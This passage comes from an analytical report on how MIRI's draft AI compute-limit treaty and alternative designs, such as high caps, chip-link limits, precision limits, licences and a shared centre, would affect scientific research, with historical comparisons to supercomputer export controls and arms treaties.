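Adapting an existing model can also break the rules. *Thomson* (2026) reports using about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to adapt a smaller general model and 4.6 × 10²³ for a larger one, both above MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³. The larger project would have exceeded the limit even if each stage of training counted as a separate run, because two stages account for 85% of its compute and at least one of them must have been over the limit by itself. A research institute that wanted to train an open model in chemistry at that scale would face the same ban.

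### Supercomputers that train nothing

MIRI's 16-chip rule applies to hardware whether or not it trains AI, and Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among the clusters it covers. The table shows how far some machines exceed the limit.

| Machine | Main chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, California | 46,080 | About 45,700 | 2,900 |
| Isambard-AI, University of Bristol | 5,448 | About 5,400 | 340 |
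| Tuolumne, California | 4,608 | About 4,600 | 290 |
| LineShine, China | 45,360 CPUs | At least 2,200 | 140 |
| Nvidia chips at the Illinois supercomputing centre | 1,056 | At least 330 | 20 |
| One server with eight Nvidia B200s | 8 | 18 | 1.1 |

The figures for El Capitan and Tuolumne use AMD's rating of about 980 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each chip. They are about two and a half times the figures in the section on military power, which used the laboratory's lower figure. The Illinois figure assumes all the chips are A100s, which are about a third as fast as H100s. The LineShine figure uses the machine's speed with 64-bit numbers, which understates its capacity for AI. The draft would cover LineShine's CPUs if owners could repurpose them for AI.

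The last row matters most to universities. A well-funded lab with the 16 H100s that MIRI envisions would stay just within the threshold. But a B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a lab that replaced two old eight-chip servers with one eight-chip B200 server would exceed it. The lab would have to move the server to a declared facility or have inspectors declare its own building.

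Monitoring could also slow the simulations. To tell permitted work from AI training, the treaty's technical body could limit the speed of the links between chips, the speed of the chips, or the precision of their numbers. A climate model divides the atmosphere into blocks and exchanges results between neighbouring blocks after every step, so slower links could leave its chips idle. Limiting precision might do less harm, since most simulations use 64-bit numbers and AI rarely does. If inspectors still couldn't verify what a machine was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

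The draft also asks governments to avoid putting AI chips and ordinary computer hardware in the same facility. Scientific computing centres routinely house both, and each of El Capitan's main chips combines a CPU and a GPU in one package. Scher and colleagues accept that the inconvenience of separating the two kinds of hardware might outweigh the benefit.

Many scientific jobs now mix simulation with AI. Researchers used a small AI model to screen 22 billion chemical compounds in 40 minutes on 256 of the linked computers that make up Aurora, an American supercomputer. Another project combined protein design with AI training on five supercomputers and sustained more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to *Scalable Agentic Reasoning for Designing Biologics Targeting Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025). At that speed, a job reaches 10²² FLOP in under three hours. Inspectors would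 have to work out how many of those operations were training, and they can't do that with the power and current detectors tested so far.

### Science with general models

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models had designed new proteins using reasoning and code. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets. Of the 322 tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) attached, including at least one for each target, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). In a second experiment, the models rewrote parts of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions attached to their targets.

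A low cap would have done little harm to protein designers' work in the first experiment. RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, although that test and the first experiment may not have been equally hard. GPT-6.2 also needed specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which designs to test. But the gap between general and specialised models is closing. On a computer benchmark for building proteins around a given feature, 凤凰网 reports that 43.7% of designs by OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

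Mathematicians have no comparable specialised substitute. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

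These results give some idea of what a year of frontier progress is worth to science. If governments had adopted MIRI's draft in November 2025, when MIRI published it, nobody could have trained the GPT-6 models, because even GPT-4 had used ten times the permitted compute. Researchers would have kept the models of 2025. The mathematicians might eventually have found the proof themselves, in which case the loss would have been a delay of unknown length. It is unclear whether a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would have stopped GPT-6, because OpenAI doesn't usually publish its training compute.

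### MIRI's limits on research

MIRI's draft is unusual in restricting ideas as well as computation. It covers four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they greatly increase its abilities or reduce the compute it needs
- ways to train models across many sites, outside monitored facilities
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

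An international office would class each project as controlled or prohibited. Officials would monitor and review controlled projects, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a compute cap would fail without such restrictions. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. A single invention can also match about two years of this progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven.

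The draft permits and encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials and climate models, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. The technical body could exempt medical or other safe projects from the 10²⁴ limit, but either the United States or China could veto an exemption. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up beneficial AI capabilities. They hope it will do negligible damage to research outside AI, but expect somewhat broad restrictions on AI research.

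Restrictions on AI research could also affect biology, because methods for DNA often work on text too. Evo 2 uses a new design that Asimov Press describes as more efficient than a standard transformer on long sequences. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* compares three designs for training models on DNA and finds that the one used in Meta's Llama language models makes the best use of additional compute. Under MIRI's draft, officials would have to decide whether such a study was permitted biology or restricted AI research. If a new design for DNA also made chatbots much cheaper to train, its inventors might not be allowed to publish it.

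The rules on chips would also affect scientists who never use AI. Most large scientific computers now get their speed from GPUs, so a ban on designing better ones would slow progress in climate, earthquake and materials simulation. The draft would also let the United States and China limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest expansion. A weather service could keep its current computer, but might wait much longer for one that forecasts in finer detail.

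Governments would enforce the research limits by interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, but about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Many of these attendees work at universities, where research is open and students come and go each year.

### Approval, secrecy and inspection

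Under MIRI's approval process, a team planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to open its code and data to officials and wait for both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve it. Officials could still stop the run later if they saw worrying abilities.

The wait could take far longer than the work. On a cluster like EDEN's, a run the size of AlphaFold's would take

1.4 × 10²² ÷ (1,008 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 35,000 seconds

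or about ten hours. If approval took 30 days, the team would spend more than 98% of the time waiting. Developers also rarely get a model right the first time. Officials would approve a set of small changes in advance, but a team that discovered a serious mistake would probably have to apply again.

Access to data could be an even bigger obstacle. Scher and colleagues propose that officials view health records and trade secrets only under supervision, with a log of what they see and no right to remove storage devices. But patients who let a hospital use their records for research may not have agreed to let foreign officials read them. Companies would also worry about sharing their data. Basecamp Research collected EDEN's genetic data over five years in 28 countries, and the data are one of its main advantages over competitors. If a team refused access, officials could reject its application.

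Large centres could probably afford the monitoring equipment. At $30,000 a chip, Isambard-AI's chips would be worth about $163 million. Cankaya's target cost for MIRI's monitoring system is 1 to 10% of the cost of the hardware, which would be $1.6 million to $16 million for Isambard-AI. But the system's separate checking computers would make little sense for a laboratory with one server.

Moving the server to a shared facility and using it remotely, as MIRI's draft allows, would suit a team that trains models on public data. It would be harder for a laboratory whose microscope produces terabytes of images a day, or one that needs results in time to adjust a running experiment.

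### Existing models and future gains

A ban on new training would leave a lot of science unaffected for years. People have downloaded Evo 2 more than 100,000 times from one popular site, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, and researchers have used it to design the complete genome of a virus that infects bacteria. Under MIRI's draft, they could keep using it. They could also train the 40-billion-parameter version further on about 42 billion letters of DNA, the length of some 13 human genomes, before reaching 10²² FLOP and needing approval. With approval, they could use ten times as much compute.

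A limit would restrict more civilian research as scientists collected more data. In March 2026, Basecamp Research (2026) announced a plan to gather DNA from more than 100 million new species and expand the known genetic diversity a hundredfold. If EDEN's training data also grew a hundredfold, training a model of the same size would take about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be illegal under a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP but legal with a licence if the ban were set at 10²⁷. If the model also had ten times as many parameters, its training would exceed 10²⁷ FLOP too.

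How soon biologists will want such models is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest protein and DNA language models grew about 3.7-fold a year from 2021, with a plausible range of 2 to 6. If that pace had continued after Evo 2 appeared in February 2025, a biology model would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by spring 2026. Instead, EDEN, released almost a year after Evo 2, used slightly less compute than Evo 2 did. The compute used for more specialised biology models has grown more slowly, about 2.2-fold a year, and the largest of them use roughly a tenth as much as the largest protein and DNA language models.

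The benefit of extra compute also shrinks as models grow. Suppose a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05, as OpenAI researchers found for language models in 2020. Halving a model's compute would then raise its error by about 3.5%, and cutting it from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP would raise it by about 41%. A cap slightly below what scientists want would therefore do little harm to their work, but the harm would grow if the cap stayed in place while data and budgets increased.

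Nobody can yet estimate from those percentages how many medicines would be lost. OpenAI found that its specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, improved predictably with more data and parameters, but cautioned that better scores on computer tests may not make a model more useful in the laboratory.

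## Which treaty designs would spare science?

A high cap on training compute would spare science best, because nearly all scientific work would fall below it. Slowing the links between chips would be the worst choice, because it would cripple a large climate simulation but barely delay a military targeting model. No design can allow medical research and stop weapons work by measuring computation alone. Officials would have to judge projects by their purpose, which governments have tried with supercomputers, uranium and chemicals, with mixed results.

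### Four test cases

Four projects bring out the differences between the designs:

- a protein model that takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about as much as EDEN or Evo 2
- a climate simulation on 20,000 chips
- a university cluster of 64 H100s
- a military targeting model that takes 10²³ FLOP to train

*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes a real counterpart to the climate case, a simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, land and carbon cycle on a 1.25-kilometre grid. The simulation used 20,480 chips of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, and covered about 146 days of climate per day of computing.

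The table lists one concrete rule for each design. Training times assume 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, or 128 under the link limit, which confines each run to one group of that size.

| Design | Protein model | Climate simulation | University cluster | Targeting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cap: ban above 10²⁷ FLOP | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Low cap with exemptions: MIRI's draft | Illegal without an exemption | Legal at a monitored site | Legal at a monitored site | Legal with approval |
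| Link limit: 1 megabit a second between groups of 128 chips | 15 months instead of two | Thousands of times slower | No effect | 23 days instead of three |
| Number-format limit: 32 bits or more | 2.4 years instead of two months | Little effect on suitable chips | AI about 15 times slower | Six weeks instead of three days |
| Licence for each run above 10²² FLOP | Needs a licence | No effect | Needs a licence for longer training runs | Needs a licence |
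| Shared centre for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Trains at the centre | No effect | No effect | No effect |

### A high cap with free use below it

The protein model would use 0.2% of a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and the university cluster would need more than 1,200 years to reach it. Scientists wouldn't have to apply for anything or show anyone their data. Inspection would also be easier, because only a large hidden site could break the rule.

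The army would have the same freedom. It could train 10,000 targeting models with the compute of one run at the cap. A cap above every training run on record in mid-2026 also wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks the next few models could be dangerous.

A ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would be a reasonable compromise. It would stop any new general model as large as GPT-4 without affecting any of the four test cases. The largest biology models are within a factor of five of that limit, so biologists would eventually need exemptions.

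A limit on site size could undo these benefits. *A Narrow Path* proposes a ban on clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents. If that ban covered simulations, JUPITER's climate run would be illegal even though it doesn't train an AI model. Drafters could avoid this by applying the site limit only to AI.

### Exemptions for specialised models

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a low cap and allows scientific work through exemptions. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, officials could presume approval for a whole field, so biologists could plan projects without worrying about each decision. The protein model is too large for this presumption and would need its own exemption from the ban.

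The draft permits research that doesn't advance general abilities, so a model that only finds tanks in photographs would pass as easily as one that only designs proteins. An army would have to show inspectors its code and data, but the draft doesn't instruct them to refuse a run for being military. To keep its data secret, the army could shrink the project below 10²² FLOP, where it wouldn't need approval.

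Inspectors could more easily check an exemption based on training data. A protein model learns from sequences of amino acids, and inspectors with access to the data could confirm that it contained no ordinary text or computer code. This would stop a company from passing off a chatbot as a biology model. An exempt model could still be dangerous, because one that designs medicines might also help someone design a toxin.

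### Chemical weapons and bans by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and its type and quantity fit that use. Permitted uses include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. Waterworks can therefore buy chlorine by the tonne. For the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents, each country may hold no more than one tonne in total.

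The quantity test would work well for chips. If a weather service declared 50,000 chips for forecasts that needed 5,000, inspectors could ask what the other 45,000 were for without reading any of its data.

The purpose test for chemical weapons is harder to copy in a compute treaty. Nearly all governments agree that chemical weapons are illegitimate, but none of the proposed compute treaties bans military AI. Inspectors cannot check for forbidden purposes until governments agree on which military uses to forbid.

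An owner can also turn a civilian product to military use after an inspection. International investigators found that Syrian government forces had released chlorine over Syrian towns after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. A trained model would be even easier to divert than chlorine, because a hospital could send the army a copy and keep using the original.

### Slower links between chips

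Slower links between groups of chips could leave a data centre able to run existing models but not train large new ones. This method, one of the options in MIRI's draft, works because training requires the groups to exchange more data. In a large training run, each group holds a copy of the model and works on different examples, and after every step the groups have to combine their adjustments to the model. To run an existing model, a group only has to receive questions and send back answers.

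Scher and Thiergart work through an example based on Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Each group of 128 H100s holds one copy. At two bytes per parameter, the adjustments amount to

405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

and each group has to send and receive that much every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. Inference needs at most 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less.

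Newer training methods reduce this difference. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that they could rapidly make such limits less effective. Scher and Thiergart allow for these methods by assuming that groups exchange data a hundredth as often and send a hundredth as much each time, which takes 13 megabytes a second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit (0.125 megabytes) a second. At that speed, an exchange that should take place every ten minutes would take 18 hours, so training would be about 100 times slower.

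Inspectors could check cables and switches without seeing any code or data, which might appeal to both companies and armed forces. But under the limit, loading Llama 3.1 into a group's memory would take 75 days, so operators would need to open the fast links briefly, perhaps every 48 hours. A hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone's could also get around the limit, so each group might need a metal enclosure to block radio signals.

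The limit would hurt a climate simulation far more than AI training, because neighbouring blocks of the atmosphere have to exchange results at every step. JUPITER's 20,480 chips would form 160 groups, each covering a block of about two million grid columns, with roughly 5,700 of them along its edges. If each column has 90 layers and 12.5 variables, stored as 64-bit (8-byte) numbers, one exchange involves

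5,700 × 90 × 12.5 × 8 bytes ≈ 51 megabytes

At 1 megabit a second, that takes nearly seven minutes. At JUPITER's actual speed, a step of ten simulated seconds takes about 0.07 seconds, so the simulation would run roughly 6,000 times slower. This rough estimate leaves out the ocean. Klocke and colleagues report that one part of their ocean calculation requires communication across the whole machine, with very little computation in between.

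AI developers can let each group of chips train alone for a hundred steps before it shares its results. Climate scientists can't do the same, because each block of simulated atmosphere needs data from neighbouring blocks to account for weather moving in. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that limits on the links between chips could unintentionally affect other kinds of work.

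A single group of 128 chips could train the targeting model in 23 days. The same group would take about seven and a half months to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for MIRI's ban. A treaty could make an exception to let climate centres keep their fast links, but inspectors would then have to check that the centres weren't training models.

### Limits on number formats

A limit on number formats would rely on the fact that traditional simulations use more precise numbers than AI does. Simulations traditionally use 64-bit numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits, while the 16-bit numbers common in AI keep about three. Training repeatedly corrects a model's errors, so it tolerates rough arithmetic that could ruin a long simulation.

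A rule allowing only 64-bit arithmetic would slow AI considerably on some chips. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) lists the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second but only 34 trillion 64-bit ones, although its matrix units can double the 64-bit rate. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 1 to 2.5 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of a month. The effect would be much weaker on the SW26010-Pro, a Chinese supercomputer processor that is only four times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones.

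#### Chips with less 64-bit capacity

Chip makers are giving up 64-bit capacity to make room for AI. Nvidia's B200 performs about 40 trillion 64-bit operations a second, but its successor, the B300, performs only about 1.3 trillion, according to Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, goes back up to 33 trillion, which *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) describes as the level of 2022. A research centre that had bought B300s would have very slow machines under a 64-bit rule.

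Scientists can partly make up for this with emulation, which builds precise results from imprecise operations. Long multiplication uses the same principle. Someone who can multiply only single digits can work out 23 × 45 by calculating 2 × 4, 2 × 5, 3 × 4 and 3 × 5, shifting the results to the right places and adding them. The Ozaki scheme works similarly on large tables of numbers, using a chip's fast 8-bit units. Nvidia added the method to its mathematical software in October 2025 and rates Rubin at about 200 trillion emulated 64-bit operations a second for this kind of multiplication.

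Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, argues that 8-bit arithmetic can do most of the computation in many kinds of simulation. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) disagree in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*. They estimate that the method suits less than 10% of scientific computing, and find that it can roughly triple the memory a calculation needs. They work for AMD, which sells rival chips, but their measurements cover 11 scientific programs and benchmarks. They project that on AMD's own MI455X, which has little 64-bit capacity, slow arithmetic would limit the speed of about 100 of the 131 routines they studied.

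A 64-bit rule would be a bad idea whichever side is right. If Matsuoka is right, many simulations will soon consist mainly of 8-bit operations, as AI workloads do, and the rule would forbid them. If the AMD researchers are right, most simulations need 64-bit units that many new chips barely have.

#### Science in 32 and 16 bits

Scientists are also choosing less precise numbers to save time and memory. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its main forecasting model with 32-bit numbers. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) reports that switching to this format cut computing time by about 40% without making forecasts worse. The centre used the savings to raise the number of atmospheric layers in its ensemble forecasts from 91 to 137.

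Switching to 32-bit numbers takes care, for example in ocean models. Seawater contains about 35 grams of salt per kilogram, and near 35 the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers is about 0.000004, so the computer partly or entirely loses any smaller change. *FESOM2.8 in single precision* (Cheedela, Koldunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a first 60-year simulation with 32-bit numbers in which the ocean steadily lost salt and ended up with 129 zettajoules too little heat, equal to about two centuries of the world's energy use at the present rate.

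The researchers fixed the problem by doing a few sensitive steps in 64 bits and carrying each rounding error over to the next step. The heat difference fell to at most 1.5 zettajoules, compared with 1.0 between two 64-bit runs, and the model still ran 1.35 times faster than in 64 bits.

Some simulations can use even lower precision, and researchers have run a fluid model entirely in 16 bits. But *Reduced and mixed precision turbulent flow simulations using explicit finite difference schemes* (2025) finds that 16-bit numbers alone are too inaccurate for its turbulence test, while mixtures of 16 and 32 bits work well.

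A minimum precision of 32 bits would therefore spare much more science than one of 64, and would still make AI about 15 times slower on an H100. But it would slow the protein model just as much as the targeting model, and a country could compensate by using 15 times as many chips. It also would not slow nuclear weapons simulations. According to NVIDIA (2026), its Vera Rubin platform will power new supercomputers at two open-science centres and at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

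Limits on number formats might work better as an option than as a general rule. A climate centre that never trained AI models could lock its chips' low-precision units in return for lighter inspections. Inspectors would need a reliable lock, which today's on-chip security can't guarantee.

### Licences for each large run

Licensing lets officials ask what a project is for before it starts. How much this burdens science depends largely on the threshold. None of the four test cases would need a licence if the requirement began at 10²⁵ FLOP, as in *A Narrow Path*. If it began at 10²², both models would need one, and so would any training run that used all 64 of the university's chips for more than four and a half days.

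Under MIRI's later draft, a slow or hostile inspector could block a laboratory just by not replying. The earlier rule, which lets a run go ahead if officials don't reply within 30 days, would be much better for science, and officials could still stop a run that worried them.

It also matters who issues the licence, because a government would rarely refuse its own army, while a rival government might refuse even a hospital. *Keep the Future Human* suggests that chips could require digital signatures from several authorities before they run. If three out of five had to sign, no government could single-handedly approve its own project or block a foreign one. But this would also depend on secure chips.

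Licences for training a model offer little protection after training ends, since a laboratory could then pass the model to an air force. Licences for machines are easier to enforce because a supercomputer stays in one place.

### A Cray for the monsoon

The United States tried this with India in the 1980s. India wanted at least two American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon, but the same machines could help design nuclear weapons. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reports that negotiators reached a tentative deal on safeguards in December 1986, after a year of deadlock.

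India and the United States signed agreements in October 1987. India had asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24 but settled for a one-processor XMP-14 for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, report that the machine remained under direct American security at a weather centre in New Delhi until 1994, and that the United States blocked its use for space and nuclear research.

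India's forecasters got their computer, but it is less clear that the safeguards would have stopped a determined cheat. Cray officials defended the safeguards by citing complaints in the Indian press that Americans had refused to let aeronautical engineers use the weather computer. The source is a news article reposted on a Cray history site as *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021). Cray was selling India another machine at the time, so it had a reason to praise the safeguards.

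The guards turned away people who asked openly. Someone who disguised a weapons calculation as a weather forecast would have been a harder test. The refusal also shows that such guards can hinder research, since aeronautical engineers design civilian aircraft as well as military ones.

The same difficulty arose in January 1993, when President George H. W. Bush went ahead with plans to sell China a Cray supercomputer that China said it would use only for weather forecasting. Time magazine reported that the Defense Department and intelligence agencies had objected, and that the machine could simulate nuclear reactions.

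American officials later relied more on performance thresholds. The audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 1998) describes how the government raised them in 1996 and divided countries into four tiers by risk. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that an American committee on nuclear exports had voted against selling a Cray supercomputer to a closed Israeli site because nobody could check on it there. After a threshold rose, computers below 7,000 million operations a second no longer needed a security plan, and officials could approve the sale.

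A compute treaty could separate these two decisions. Scientists could gain more freedom as the threshold rose, while military sites kept the same checks.

### Peaceful nuclear power under inspection

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises every member's right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In return, members without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues count 191 members and more than 700 monitored facilities. They base their draft treaty on a similar bargain, in which members may own and make AI chips under supervision, while countries outside the treaty by default can't buy them.

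A right to peaceful computing, modelled on Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would protect scientists better than the draft's exemptions. Officials might then have to give a specific reason for refusing a training run.

Nuclear inspectors can tell civilian material from weapons material by physical differences that chips lack. Most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5% of the isotope U-235, while weapons typically need about 90%. Inspectors can measure the percentage and weigh the material, whereas a computation leaves no material to examine. Even with these measurements, the nuclear treaty didn't stop North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

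### A shared computing centre

Governments could also share computing equipment. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which members can buy if their usual supply fails. The reserve gives them less reason to enrich uranium themselves. A shared computing centre would apply the same idea to AI. Countries would give up training runs above, say, 10²⁴ FLOP at home, and their scientists could apply to carry them out at the centre.

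The centre wouldn't have to be very large. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform

4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP per year

which is enough for about 60 protein models of the size in the test case. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $300 million. The climate simulation alone would need twice as many chips as the centre had, so simulations would be better off at national centres.

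Scientists already share large facilities. ECMWF runs weather forecasts for a group of mostly European countries. CERN's founding convention bars the particle physics laboratory near Geneva from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Openness is a good safeguard in particle physics because the discovery of a new particle has little military use.

AI models are different because any army could download a published one and adapt it. If the centre kept its models secret, other scientists couldn't build on them as they have on Evo 2. The centre could instead let approved researchers use its models remotely, though the researchers would have less freedom to change them.

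A centre for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP wouldn't affect the targeting model, which an army could train in its own country. Companies would also have to send valuable data abroad. Scher and Thiergart say work on data centres that rival governments can trust would have to start early. If countries banned large domestic runs before such a centre existed, scientists would have nowhere to carry them out.

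## How long would a compute limit keep working?

A fixed cap on training compute would probably lose much of its effect within a few years, even if every country obeyed it. Better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations. Better chips make those operations cheaper and easier to hide, and users can get better results from a finished model by running it for longer. Governments would have to keep revising the cap or restrict something else as well.

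### Better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, then

compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ *r*ᵗ

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that *r* was about 3, based on language models from 2012 to 2023. This is also the rate that MIRI uses in its case for research restrictions, and it gives the time for the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP as

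log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

A single H100 could then do the training in about nine and a half months.

Most newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that

ability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

where *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used the same methods throughout. The average was 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20.

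In the same data, the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and roughly 0.3 of that came from better algorithms and training data. A treaty that froze only training compute might therefore do no more than halve the pace of progress.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly developers reduced the compute needed to reach existing abilities. It fell by a factor of 16 or 60 per year, depending on how the results are averaged. MIRI expects a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only 1.6 when the data and model size stay the same.

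The last column of the table shows how long it would be before a run at MIRI's limit could match the largest run on record as of mid-2026.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | From 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | From 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6 | 9.8 years | 13 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
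| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| MIRI, catching up | 20 | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |

The higher figures partly reflect distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Distillation would help someone copy an existing model under a cap, but it wouldn't by itself produce abilities that no model had yet.

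### Would a cap slow the algorithms too?

A compute limit might keep working if most efficiency improvements only help in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They retrained small models with individual innovations removed, and surveyed other studies for innovations they couldn't test. Together, these innovations explained less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

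Most of the rest seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run. By Epoch AI's reading of the experiments, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds generally, a country that stopped enlarging its training runs would also gain less from new algorithms.

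But the experiments went no higher than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³. They also didn't test better data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the recent progress. Negotiators shouldn't count on a cap alone to slow algorithmic progress. Planning for a factor of 3 to 10 a year seems sensible.

### Why falling prices are a different measure

AI prices are falling faster still, but they are a poor guide to setting a cap. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

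These are prices for running a finished model, and they also fall when chips get cheaper or companies compete harder. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but attributes only about a threefold fall to algorithms. Users may not notice the savings. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price per completed task stopped falling because newer models write much more text while they reason.

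### Better chips

A cap in FLOP counts the same operations whichever chip performs them, so new chips don't change what is legal, but they do make a violation cheaper. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, that cuts the cost of a given result almost fourfold a year. A model that costs $100 million to train would cost less than $7 million two years later.

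More countries and companies could then afford to break the rules, and they could do it at smaller sites, which are harder for inspectors to find, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

### Running a model for longer

A training cap leaves existing models in use, so people can have a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this sometimes takes as much compute as a small training run.

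Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts, and its user can recognise a correct answer. By the same arithmetic as for sampling chips, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. If the model has 100 billion parameters and each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, all 300 take

300 × 10⁵ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do that in about an hour at 10% utilisation.

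Giving a model more attempts at a problem doesn't help if it never succeeds. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes such plateaus, where extra compute stops improving results, as the main limit on getting around a cap by using more compute to run a model. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual compute might waste most of it, and getting past the plateau would take substantial research.

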